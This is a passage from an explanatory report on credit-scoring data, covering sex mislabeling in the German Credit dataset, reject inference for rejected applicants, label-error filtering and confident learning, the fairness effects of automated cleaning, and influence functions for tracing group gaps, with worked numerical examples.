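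The mistake about sex is more serious. The dataset combines sex and marital status in one feature, and one of its codes covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. The original documentation wrongly assigned each code to either men or women. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, warns that users cannot recover borrowers' sex from this feature.

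Researchers have continued to extract sex from this feature. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits it into sex and marital status, and *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) still lists gender among the dataset's attributes. Hurlin and colleagues also used the feature to compare women with men. Their experiment still shows how their method works, but its results, including the one about telephones, are not reliable evidence about women. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls experiments that extract sex from this dataset "noisy at best". Ceccon and colleagues avoided the problem by using the corrected release and comparing borrowers by age.

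These faults affect the features, not the repayment labels. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes a good borrower as one who paid every installment on time. Under that definition, someone who made one payment a week late but repaid in full would be a bad borrower, whereas the usual 90-day definition would make them a good one. The dataset has no list of known label errors, so researchers usually have to add errors themselves to test whether a cleaning method finds them.

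## Applicants who were rejected and so have no repayment record

Most lenders' repayment data, like the German Credit dataset, covers only people who got loans, which can leave out most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to the online lender LendingClub, which rejected 337,277 (86%) of them.

A lender could therefore check every label against payment histories, find no errors, and still train its model on people who don't resemble its applicants. If the lender was stricter with one group in the past, its data will contain few members of that group, and those few may be unusual. This can make a new model too lenient or too harsh toward the group.

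### When past strictness makes a model too lenient

Suppose 300 people in group A and 300 in group B apply with identical credit records. In each group, 100 people have large savings and a 95% chance of repaying, 100 have smaller savings and a 75% chance, and 100 have no savings and a 55% chance. Loan officers ask about savings but don't record the answers. They approve anyone with savings in group A, but only people with large savings in group B.

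| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 100 |
| Repaid, among those approved | 170 (85%) | 95 (95%) |
| Would repay, among all applicants | 225 (75%) | 225 (75%) |

A model that can tell the groups apart will predict an 85% chance of repayment for group A and 95% for group B, when the true figure is 75% for both. With a cutoff at 90%, it would approve everyone in group B and nobody in group A. A quarter of group B's new borrowers would default, damaging their credit records and costing the lender money.

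Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that as decision-makers become stricter with a group, a model's predictions for that group become more favorable or stay the same. They call this "bias reversal". The proof assumes that the decision-makers use information missing from the data, that the model learns from real outcomes, and that it knows or can infer each person's group. They illustrate the result with New York police searches, not loans. As they simulated more bias against Black pedestrians, a model trained on the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half.

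The choice of label can reverse this. If a lender trains on past approvals, or labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter, the model inherits the officers' bias. In the savings example, counting rejected applicants as defaulters would lower the predicted repayment rate to 57% for group A and 32% for group B.

### When past strictness makes a model too harsh

A model with few examples from a group can also rely on what it has learned about other people. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups apply with thin credit files. In group A, 70% would repay, compared with 95% in group B, where many careful people avoid borrowing. The lender approves all 400 from group A but only a random 20 from group B, so it sees 280 repayments from group A and 19 from group B.

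A model that can't distinguish the groups predicts a 71% (299/420) chance of repayment for anyone with a thin file, so with an 80% cutoff it rejects them all. If the lender had approved everyone in both groups, the model would have predicted 82.5% (660/800) and approved applicants with thin files. More examples from group B might also have helped the model learn which other features, such as regular rent payments, identify good borrowers with thin files.

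Adjusting such a model to meet a fairness measure may not solve the problem, because the lender can check repayment-based measures only on people it approved. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that a model adjusted in this way can still reflect the prejudice of the policy that produced its data.

### Reweighting approved applicants

One remedy is to weight the approved borrowers so that they resemble all applicants. The lender estimates each kind of applicant's chance of approval, then gives each approved borrower a weight of 1 divided by that chance. This is different from reweighing to balance outcomes between groups. In the thin-file example, the lender approved one in 20 people from group B, so each of them counts 20 times. Their 19 repayments become 380, and the prediction rises to the correct 82.5%. The lender can calculate these weights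 only if it knows applicants' groups or has features that reveal them.

In the savings example, reweighting doesn't help, because counting each approved person in group B as three applicants leaves the repayment rate at 95% (285 of 300). The method assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". It fails when loan officers act on information they don't record.

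The lender must also have approved at least some applicants of every kind. In 2012 LendingClub lent to none of the 180,903 applicants in the *Hidden Tails* data with credit scores below 660, so no set of weights could make its borrowers represent them. Recorded features may not be comparable either. LendingClub's files give the amount requested for rejected applicants but the amount lent for borrowers, which LendingClub may have set lower than the amount they requested.

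### Giving rejected applicants estimated labels

Reject inference means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender can add them to the training data. The crudest version labels them all as defaulters. Another, hard cutoff augmentation, uses a model trained on approved borrowers to score the rejected applicants. The lender labels those who score below some threshold as defaulters and the rest as having repaid, then retrains the model on everyone.

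Parceling divides the rejected applicants into bands by score and labels a random share of each band as defaulters. Lenders usually assume a higher default rate than they saw among approved borrowers in the same band, for example 15% instead of 10%. The higher rate can account for information that loan officers didn't record, but only if the lender guesses the right increase.

All these methods can copy the old model's mistakes back into the data. In the thin-file example, the model predicts a 71% chance of repayment for each of the 380 rejected people in group B. With a threshold of 80%, hard cutoff augmentation labels all 380 as defaulters, although 361 would have repaid. The retrained model then predicts 299 / 800, or 37%, for anyone with a thin file. If the lender instead labels 71% of the 380 as repaid, the new model predicts 71% again. This nearly doubles the training data but adds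 no information about group B, and the prediction would look accurate in a test on the assigned labels.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, comes close to this kind of circular check. A scorecard trained on approved firms rated 256 of 264 rejected firms as high risk, which the study takes as evidence that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. The firms may well have been risky, but the scorecard's ratings can't confirm that without repayment data for those firms.

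A bank's repayment records may be consistent with very different default rates among the applicants it rejected. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reexamines a German bank's data on 9,780 applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000 and saw 169 default. It concludes that the data cannot determine the quantity that reject inference is meant to correct. The bank would have the same repayment records whether 5% or half of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, but the default rate for all applicants would be about 5% in the first case and 31% in the second.

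*Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference* (Mirpourian, 2024), a guide for lenders from the nonprofit Women's World Banking, suggests matching rejected applicants with approved ones who had a similar estimated chance of approval. This could identify people whom a biased loan officer turned down for no good reason. But like reweighting, matching requires that the lender recorded every factor that matters and that the approved and rejected groups overlap.

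### Using repayments to other lenders

Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. Labels taken from these records reflect real behavior, so they don't depend on the old model's predictions. But the lender has to assume the applicant would have repaid its own loan the same way. *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, a practitioner's blog post, warns that a different lender, credit limit or set of terms can change how people repay. If rejected members of one group more often end up with expensive loans, their bureau records will exaggerate their risk, just as a lender's own records do when it overcharges a group.

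Bureau records also leave out people whom every lender rejected. If several lenders share a prejudice, the people it harms most are the least likely to have a repayment record anywhere.

### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can get direct evidence by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. In the savings example, it might approve 60 of the 200 rejected applicants in group B, of whom about 39 would repay. At that rate, 130 of the 200 would repay. Adding the 95 repayments from people it had already approved gives 225 out of 300, the correct 75%. Because the sample is random, unrecorded savings can't distort the result.

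This works only if staff don't override the random choices and the sample is large enough. With 50 people and a true repayment rate of 65%, the standard error of the estimated rate is nearly 7 percentage points. The loans also harm applicants who default, and they lose the lender money. If the lender earns $500 from each repaid loan and loses $4,500 on each default, as in the first section, it loses an average of $1,250 per applicant, or about $75,000 on 60 applicants.

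*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses synthetic data to test ways of choosing whom to approve. A lender can pick at random among applicants whose risk is uncertain, favor those more likely to repay, or consider only people whose estimated range of risk includes the cutoff. The last option should reduce losses, but it still relies on the old model. If that model badly underestimates a group's likelihood of repaying, its members may score too low to be considered.

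Random approvals also let a lender that knows applicants' groups estimate how many creditworthy people it rejects in each group, and so measure equal opportunity among all applicants.

### A test with 1,967 random approvals

Most studies of reject inference test their models on borrowers whom a lender had already approved, so they can't show how well the models work for everyone else. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has a better test, using data on small loans in Spain from the online lender Monedo. The data cover 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 that Monedo approved at random. The study counts borrowers as bad if they were delinquent for at least three consecutive months, which was true of 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of the random sample.

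They trained models with ten methods and tested each on the random sample. The table shows eight of the methods. The last column is the share of bad borrowers among the applicants each model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Bad borrowers among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
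| Label them using credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every rejected applicant as bad seriously harmed performance, and most of the other established methods made little difference. The bureau method used scores, so we can't infer from its poor result how well data on actual repayments to other lenders would work. The Heckman model estimates approval and default together, to allow for unrecorded factors that affect both.

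Kozodoi and colleagues' method, bias-aware self-learning, first discards the rejected applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, because predictions for them are least reliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. It then takes random batches of the rest and labels only the people with the highest and lowest predicted risk, adding more bad borrowers than good ones. It retrains the model after each batch and stops when the estimated performance no longer improves.

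Discarding applicants produced the largest part of the gain. This may improve accuracy but harm a group the lender used to exclude, whose members could look unusual because the lender approved so few of them.

Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from correcting how they evaluated a credit model than from correcting its training data. When they evaluated the model on accepted borrowers alone, its estimated AUC was off by about 0.12. They reduced the error to 0.01 by including rejected applicants, assigning them random repayment labels based on the probabilities implied by earlier scores, and averaging the results over many draws. In simulations, better training increased profit by as much as 2.07 cents per dollar lent, while using the better evaluation to choose an approval rate increased it by as much as 5.67 cents. However, if the earlier scores overestimate a group's risk, this evaluation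 will wrongly count many of that group's rejections as correct.

Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which probably helped the methods that assume no hidden information. When Kozodoi and colleagues simulated staff overriding decisions based on an unrecorded feature, the Heckman model outperformed their own method once overrides exceeded 20% of decisions. They measured ranking, calibration, default rates and profit, but not gaps between groups.

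### Follow-ups and gaps between groups

*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) uses three public datasets, from Taiwan, China and the United States, to simulate a bank that keeps retraining its model on the applicants it approved. The bank began with a random sample of customers, then accepted only new applicants whom its latest model expected to repay. Accuracy fell slightly over time, but precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives the model finds) improved. The bank could easily think its model was getting better while its data became less representative.

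Scarone and Baeza-Yates counted people wrongly denied loans, but didn't compare groups. Their 2026 follow-up, *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reports that retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall falls sharply. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* presents another recent method, which kept AUC competitive and did better than earlier methods on a measure designed for reject inference. Despite the word "Inclusion" in the title, neither measure compares protected groups.

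Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, measured gaps between groups using 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those funded. Because rejected applicants had no repayment outcomes, the researchers used a fifth of the data to estimate every applicant's chances of funding and default, then simulated both outcomes from those estimates.

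Researchers searched for models that were nearly as accurate as a standard one but had a smaller gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. When they used estimated labels for the rejected applicants, the search found models with a smaller gap and a similar AUC. Testing the models only on funded applicants made the gaps look smaller than they were.

This is good evidence that a lender can miss a gap by looking only at its borrowers. It is weaker evidence for reject inference, because the simulated defaults depended only on recorded features, which made the method's main assumption true by design. The search was also designed to reduce the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that estimated labels would reduce it by themselves.

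*Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how these methods affect fairness, and warns that the methods might amplify bias if a protected group is overrepresented among rejected applicants. It announces experiments on LendingClub data but gives no results. Those experiments can only compare inferred outcomes, because the data has no repayments for rejected applicants. A sample like Monedo's, with each applicant's group recorded, would allow a direct test.

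## Removing training examples whose labels look wrong

Random approvals can supply missing labels, but a lender also has thousands of existing labels, some of which may be wrong. Checking each one against a payment history takes a lot of staff time, so researchers have looked for ways to find wrong labels using only the training data. The usual approach is to train a model, compare its predictions with the recorded labels, and treat strong disagreement as a sign of error. The lender can then delete a flagged example, change its label, or have someone check the file.

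### Filtering by vote

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) describes an early filter of this kind. The method divides the training data into four parts, trains several different models on three of them, and uses each model to predict the labels in the fourth. It repeats this until every example has predictions from models that did not train on it. A majority filter drops an example if more than half of the models disagree with its label, while a consensus filter drops it only if all of them disagree. The final model trains on the remaining examples.

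Brodley and Friedl used a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor model and a linear machine. The nearest-neighbor model copies the label of the most similar past example, and the linear machine uses weighted sums of the features, much as logistic regression does.

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models mispredicts 25% of the correctly labeled examples, and their mistakes are independent. A majority filter, which drops an example when at least two predictions differ from its label, will wrongly drop 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%, of these examples. A consensus filter, which drops an example only when all three predictions differ from its label, will wrongly drop 0.25³, or about 1.6%. However, a consensus filter also keeps more wrong labels, because it keeps any label that matches at least one prediction. If each model independently misses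 25% of the wrong labels, the consensus filter will keep 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of them.

### A test on 690 credit card applications

Brodley and Friedl tried the filters on five datasets, one of which contains 690 credit card applications, 307 labeled positive and 383 negative. The labels concern whether to give the applicant a card, so they are closer to past approvals than to repayment records. They chose this dataset because such decisions are subjective. They cite American Express in Britain, where loan officers were right less than half the time about whether borderline applicants would default, while a decision tree was right 70% of the time.

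Each of the ten runs used 621 applications for training and the other 69 for testing. Up to 40% of the training labels were flipped at random, and the test labels were left unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of the linear machine, which did best on the original data.

| Training labels flipped | No filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 85.0% |
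| 5% | 81.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| 10% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 20% | 78.4% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| 30% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 77.9% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 70.7% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the majority filter restored accuracy to its original level. Its gains were statistically significant only at 10% and 20%, and neither filter produced a significant gain at 30% or above. With 69 test applications, one extra correct prediction raises a run's accuracy by 1.4 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Brodley and Friedl also warn that their tests overstate significance, partly because the ten test sets were not independent.

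Combining the three models' votes did not remove the need for filtering. With 20% of labels flipped, a majority vote of the models trained on unfiltered data was 75.7% accurate, compared with 83.5% for the linear machine trained on filtered data.

The next table shows what the filters removed, on average, from the 621 training applications.

| Training labels flipped | Wrong labels | Majority filter: wrong dropped | Majority filter: right dropped | Consensus filter: wrong dropped | Consensus filter: right dropped |
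|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34 | 27 | 115 | 18 | 42 |
| 10% | 66 | 49 | 122 | 33 | 41 |
| 20% | 130 | 88 | 123 | 53 | 36 |
| 30% | 214 | 117 | 125 | 61 | 41 |
| 40% | 291 | 142 | 132 | 69 | 38 |

At the 5% noise level, the majority filter removed 27 mislabeled examples but also 115 correctly labeled ones, about 20% of all correctly labeled examples, and it still missed 22% of the mislabeled ones. The consensus filter removed far fewer correctly labeled examples but missed nearly half of the mislabeled ones. At the 40% noise level, about 52% of the examples the majority filter removed were mislabeled, compared with 47% of the whole training set, so it did little better than removing applications at random.

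These counts treat every label that the researchers didn't flip as correct. Some of the original decisions may have been bad, in which case the filters did somewhat better than the table suggests.

The filters discarded more good examples than they would have if the models' mistakes were independent. With 5% of labels flipped, the three models misclassified between 18% and 25% of the test applicants. Even if each model had misclassified 25%, independent mistakes would have led the majority filter to discard 16% of the good examples and the consensus filter 1.6%. They actually discarded 20% and 7%, so all three models must have misclassified many of the same applicants.

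Filtering sometimes improved accuracy even when Brodley and Friedl had not flipped any labels. The majority filter raised the nearest-neighbor model's accuracy from 78.1% to 81.5%. The original data may have contained errors, but this model copies the label of the single most similar past applicant, so removing surprising examples may improve its accuracy whether or not their labels are wrong.

The experiment is evidence that cleaning labels can make a model more accurate, at least when the errors are random and not too common. Brodley and Friedl did not measure gaps between groups.

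### Correct labels that look like mistakes

A filter cannot distinguish a borrower who repaid when most similar people defaulted from a defaulter whom the lender mistakenly recorded as having repaid. Brodley and Friedl call correct but unusual cases "exceptions" and warn that a filter may delete them.

This happened on a large scale in another of their datasets, which graded 3,833 days in part of Australia by the severity of bushfires. Even when the researchers had added no errors, the majority filter cut the number of fire days in the training data from 972 to 49, while the number of days without fire fell only from 2,481 to about 2,096.

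The decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, but predicting "no fire" every day would have been right about 70% of the time, so the increase alone doesn't show that the filter worked well. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather features could not separate the grades of fire, or that the original grades were too subjective.

The same thing can happen to a small group of borrowers. Suppose 200 people in a lender's records have never had a credit card. 180 of them were unable to get one, and 72 of those 180 repaid their loans. The other 20 belong to a community that avoids cards, and 19 of them repaid. A model that can't tell the two groups apart predicts a 45.5% (91/200) chance of repayment for all 200, so it classifies them as defaulters.

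If most of the filter's models do the same, a majority filter deletes all 91 repayments. This leaves the community with one record, a default, and the next model learns that people without cards never repay. A consensus filter would keep the community's 19 repayments if at least one model could identify its members, perhaps from their rent payments. This is the main reason to prefer a consensus filter when data is scarce, as it usually is for small groups.

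Filtering also makes models simpler. On the credit data, before the researchers flipped any labels, the consensus filter cut the average decision tree from 76 end points to 48. A smaller tree makes a rejection easier to explain, but some of the lost branches may have described unusual people correctly.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is a newer method that uses predicted probabilities instead of votes. The difference matters in lending because most borrowers repay. A model may give even a risky borrower only a 40% chance of default, so a filter based only on the more likely outcome would flag nearly every recorded default as an error.

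Suppose a lender has eight past loans, each with a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

| Loan | Recorded label | Predicted chance of default | Confident outcome | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | 4% | Repaid | No |
| 2 | Repaid | 6% | Repaid | No |
| 3 | Repaid | 10% | Repaid | No |
| 4 | Repaid | 30% | None | No |
| 5 | Repaid | 48% | Default | Yes |
| 6 | Defaulted | 70% | Default | No |
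| 7 | Defaulted | 50% | Default | No |
| 8 | Defaulted | 15% | Repaid | Yes |

The method first sets a threshold for each outcome, equal to the average predicted chance of that outcome among the loans recorded as having it. The threshold is about 80% for repayment, based on five loans, and 45% for default, based on three. A loan's "confident outcome" is the one whose threshold its prediction reaches, or the more probable one if it reaches both. Loan 5's confident outcome is default because its 48% predicted chance of default is above 45%, even though its predicted chance of repayment is slightly higher. Loan 8's is repayment because its 85% predicted chance of repayment is above 80%. Loan 4 reaches neither threshold, so it has no confident outcome.

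The method then counts how often each recorded label occurs with each confident outcome. Of the four loans recorded as repaid that have a confident outcome, one is a mismatch, so the method estimates that a quarter of "repaid" labels are wrong. It estimates that a third of "defaulted" labels are wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes several ways to turn these results into a list of suspected errors. The simplest flags every mismatch, as in the table. Others use the estimated error rates to decide how many labels to flag.

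Both flagged labels could easily be correct. About half of borrowers with a 48% risk of default will repay, and about one in seven with a 15% risk will default. A safe borrower may default simply because they lost their job, whereas a picture of a cat labeled "dog" is almost certainly mislabeled. If a lender has 1,000 borrowers with a 10% risk of default, about 100 will be correctly labeled as defaulting. Changing those labels to "repaid" would train the next model to predict that these borrowers carry no risk.

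### When the errors follow a pattern

These methods work best when wrong labels are scattered among many similar examples with correct ones. If a lender's errors follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern. Suppose one branch wrongly recorded 60 of its 100 repaid loans as defaults. A model that can identify the branch will predict default for its customers, so a filter will keep the 60 wrong labels and drop the 40 correct ones.

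Label errors can mislead confident learning even when they are a minority. In the earlier example of 300 women and 700 men, 90% of each group repaid, but the lender recorded 54 of the women's repayments as defaults. If the model can learn only a person's sex from the features, it predicts a 28% chance of default for every woman and 10% for every man. The confident-learning thresholds are then about 20% for default and 85% for repayment.

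| Recorded label | People | Labels actually wrong | Confident outcome | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, repaid | 216 | 0 | Default | Yes |
| Women, defaulted | 84 | 54 | Default | No |
| Men, repaid | 630 | 0 | Repaid | No |
| Men, defaulted | 70 | 0 | Repaid | Yes |

The simplest version of the method flags 286 correct labels and none of the 54 wrong ones. If the lender flipped the flagged labels, its records would show that every woman defaulted and every man repaid. A more cautious version might flag a label only if the model also assigns the other outcome a higher probability. That version would not flag the women who repaid, but it would still miss all 54 errors.

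A majority filter would fail differently. The model gives everyone a more than 50% chance of repaying, so the filter would drop all 154 recorded defaults, 100 of which actually happened. Results would rarely be this extreme with real data, which has more features, but any feature related to sex would push them in the same direction.

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tools for finding label errors, explains that most early methods, including confident learning, assume that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true label. Label bias breaks this assumption because the chance also depends on the person's group, so some later versions estimate error rates separately for each group.

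A model can learn a systematic error from its training labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven student volunteers spent about two years checking the labels of 400,000 scanned documents. About 10.5% were wrong, including 31% of those labeled as letters. Of the "letters" that reviewers relabeled, 84% became "memos". Models trained on the original labels also confused the two and were confident in the wrong labels, so Larson and Leach concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

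Lenders' errors can also come from a rule applied to many accounts, such as software that records every deferred payment as a missed one. A lender that knows about such a fault should search its records for the affected accounts and correct them all, which doesn't require a model.

### What happened when researchers flipped suspicious labels

*Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested how automatically repairing missing values, unusual values and label errors affects both accuracy and gaps between groups. The study trained and evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets. Two of these, German Credit and a set of 150,000 records from a Kaggle competition, concern credit. Two others concern income, and one concerns heart disease.

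The study evaluated 100 models for each combination of dataset, cleaning method and model type (logistic regression, nearest neighbors or gradient-boosted trees). To repair labels, it used cleanlab, a software package that implements confident learning, and flipped every training label the package flagged, but no test labels. It counted a change as an improvement or a deterioration only if the change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

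The table shows the results for label repair. The first three columns of results cover 21 comparisons between groups defined by one characteristic, such as women and men. The last three cover 12 comparisons between groups defined by two characteristics, such as Black women and White men.

| Measure | One characteristic: better | No clear change | Worse | Two characteristics: better | No clear change | Worse |
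|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13 (62%) | 3 (14%) | 5 (24%) | 8 (67%) | 1 (8%) | 3 (25%) |
| Equal opportunity | 17 (81%) | 3 (14%) | 1 (5%) | 12 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 7 (33%) | 4 (19%) | 10 (48%) | 4 (33%) | 0 | 8 (67%) |

Demographic parity worsened more than 75% of the time for both kinds of group.

Accuracy and fairness often moved in different directions. In the 21 comparisons based on one characteristic, equal opportunity improved in all five cases where accuracy fell. In the 13 cases where accuracy rose, predictive parity improved in seven and worsened in four. A lender therefore could not tell from a change in accuracy how the gap in equal opportunity or predictive parity had changed.

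Equal opportunity improved while demographic parity worsened, which can happen when groups repay at different rates. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and a new model approves 90% of good applicants in each group instead of 70%. This alone adds 16 percentage points to group A's approval rate and only 10 to group B's, so the gap in approval rates can grow while good applicants in both groups benefit.

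Guha and colleagues say the models trained on cleaned data became "less conservative", meaning more willing to approve. In an earlier version of the article, they interpreted the same equal opportunity and predictive parity results as evidence that the models had become more conservative toward disadvantaged groups. Those two measures can't show which interpretation is right, because they measure differences between groups rather than how many people each model approved.

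The researchers do not report label-repair results separately for the two credit datasets, so we don't know whether those datasets followed the overall pattern. They also took sex from the German Credit feature that does not reliably record it, so any results for that dataset that depend on sex are doubtful.

Nobody knows which labels in these five datasets are wrong. The higher accuracy suggests that flipping labels helped the models predict the recorded outcomes, but Brodley and Friedl's nearest-neighbor result shows that accuracy can improve even when the data contain few real errors. If the test labels are biased, even the improvement in equal opportunity may be misleading. The study also did not report calibration, which matters to a lender that sets its cutoff at a particular default rate.

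In most cases, cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group's labels than of the disadvantaged group's. The privileged group's records may have contained more errors, but Guha and colleagues suggest that current tools may instead detect mainly the kinds of error that affect the majority. A low number of flags in a small group is therefore weak evidence that its labels are accurate.

Other forms of cleaning had worse effects on equal opportunity. For groups defined by one characteristic, filling in missing values worsened it in 37% of cases and improved it in 15%. Replacing unusual values worsened it in 49% and improved it in 4%. Across all three kinds of cleaning, the researchers examined 60 combinations of dataset, group, type of error and fairness measure, and found a cleaning method that improved both accuracy and fairness for only 17 of them.

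They also found that CleanML, the software they had built on, had a serious bug that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. They fixed it and ran the whole study twice to confirm that the results matched.

### How reliable the tools are now

Goswami and colleagues compared four methods on 17 datasets of images, text, time series and tables. They added errors to as many as 40% of the labels, checked whether each method found them, then deleted the flagged examples and trained new models. SimiFeat, which compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbors, was best at finding errors overall, and confident learning was consistently the worst.

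The table shows some of the final models' F1 scores on the test data for two tabular datasets. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

| Dataset and added errors | No cleaning | SimiFeat | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 84.0 | 84.0 | 79.9 |
| Adult, uniformly random | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| Adult, dependent on a person's features | 82.5 | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| COMPAS, none | 67.2 | 66.6 | 63.7 |
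| COMPAS, dependent on the true label | 54.3 | 66.2 | 35.5 |
| COMPAS, dependent on a person's features | 61.6 | 63.7 | 48.6 |

SimiFeat helped a lot in one of these cases and made little difference in the others. Confident learning made the model worse in all six. Across all the datasets, cleaning with the other three methods did not significantly improve the models. The final models were neural networks, which can often tolerate some label errors, so the results may differ for the boosted trees and logistic regressions that lenders use. Goswami and colleagues also did little tuning, because a user who doesn't know where the errors are can't easily tune a detector.

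*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports much better results for confident learning. On several versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the method ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one at least 96.7% of the time, and 92% to 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On photographs of food, only 46% to 80% of flagged labels were wrong. On a version of a harder photograph collection, the method estimated that 34.7% of labels were wrong, when the true figure was 41.3%.

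The two studies got very different results on CIFAR-10, where confident learning was the worst of the four methods in AQuA. A likely reason is the quality of the underlying model, because the accuracy of its predictions limits how well confident learning can work. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the performance of even strong versions of confident learning varies significantly between datasets and types of error. Its own method combines several detectors and learns how to weight them from a dataset's characteristics. A lender therefore can't assume that a tool that worked on photographs, or even on another lender's records, will work on its own loans.

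In AQuA, uniformly random label errors were among the easiest to find, but they may also be the least harmful. Errors that depended on a person's features or true label were much harder to find. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) tested 22 models on 15 tabular datasets, including one on home-equity credit lines. Many models still performed well with up to 40% random errors, but errors concentrated in a particular subgroup did more damage. When such errors affected only 7% of labels, the AUC of one type of neural network fell by an average of 4.4%.

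Biased errors can also widen a model's fairness gaps while its performance appears stable, as happened on an unemployment dataset, where 30% biased errors increased another neural network's predictive-parity gap by 700%. These benchmarks suggest that detection tools work best on errors that do models little harm and worst on those most likely to cause unfair rejections.

### Using flags to decide which files to check

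A method that is too unreliable to delete examples automatically can still help a lender decide which files to check first. In Brodley and Friedl's credit experiment with 5% of labels flipped, the majority filter flagged 142 applications, 27 of which had wrong labels. A random sample of 142 would have contained about eight wrong labels. A reviewer could also have kept the 115 correctly labeled applications that the filter would have deleted.

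CINCER, one of the four methods in AQuA, gives an expert a suspicious label to check, along with another training example that helps explain why the label looks wrong. This could help a loan reviewer notice, for instance, that two borrowers with the same payment history have different labels.

But Goswami and colleagues point out that experts who see only flagged examples can't tell how many errors the tool has missed. A lender should therefore also check random samples of unflagged labels in each group. In the example of the women's repayments, a reviewer who checked all 286 flagged files would find no errors and might conclude that the records were accurate, even though nearly two-thirds of the unflagged loans recorded as defaults had actually been repaid.

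## Tracing an unfair result back to particular training labels

After measuring a gap between two groups, an auditor can look for the training labels that produced it. The obvious way is to change one label, retrain the model, measure the gap again, and repeat for every label. With 50,000 loans, that means training 50,000 models. Thandri and Pradhan (2025), in *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*, timed this approach on census data from Iowa and needed 34 minutes to choose a single label to change. An influence function, which estimates the effect of each change without retraining, took six seconds.

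### How far one label moves a gap

Influence functions date back to robust statistics in the 1970s, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). They estimate how much the model's weights would change if one label changed, and then how much that would change the gap between groups.

Training finds the weights that minimize the average loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero.

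Now change one of the n labels. Only that example's loss changes. If its gradient was g with the old label and is g′ with the new one, the average gradient at the old weights becomes (g′ − g) / n, and the weights must move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives

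change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹(g′ − g) / n

The auditor then multiplies this by the gradient of the group measure, which gives the rate at which the gap changes with each weight:

change in gap ≈ −(gradient of gap) · H⁻¹(g′ − g) / n

Only g′ − g differs from one label to the next, so the auditor computes the gradient of the gap and the inverse Hessian once.

In the earlier example of 300 women and 700 men, the lender recorded 54 of the women's repayments as defaults. A logistic regression with one weight for women and one for men predicts that 72% of women and 90% of men will repay, a gap of 18 points. Suppose the auditor changes one woman's label from "defaulted" to "repaid".

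| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Change in her loss gradient, g′ − g | −1 |
| Hessian for the women's weight | 0.3 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.0605 |
| Change in the women's weight | 1 / (1,000 × 0.0605) = 0.0165 |
| Gradient of the gap for that weight | −0.72 × 0.28 = −0.202 |
| Change in the gap | −0.202 × 0.0165 = −0.0033, or −0.33 points |

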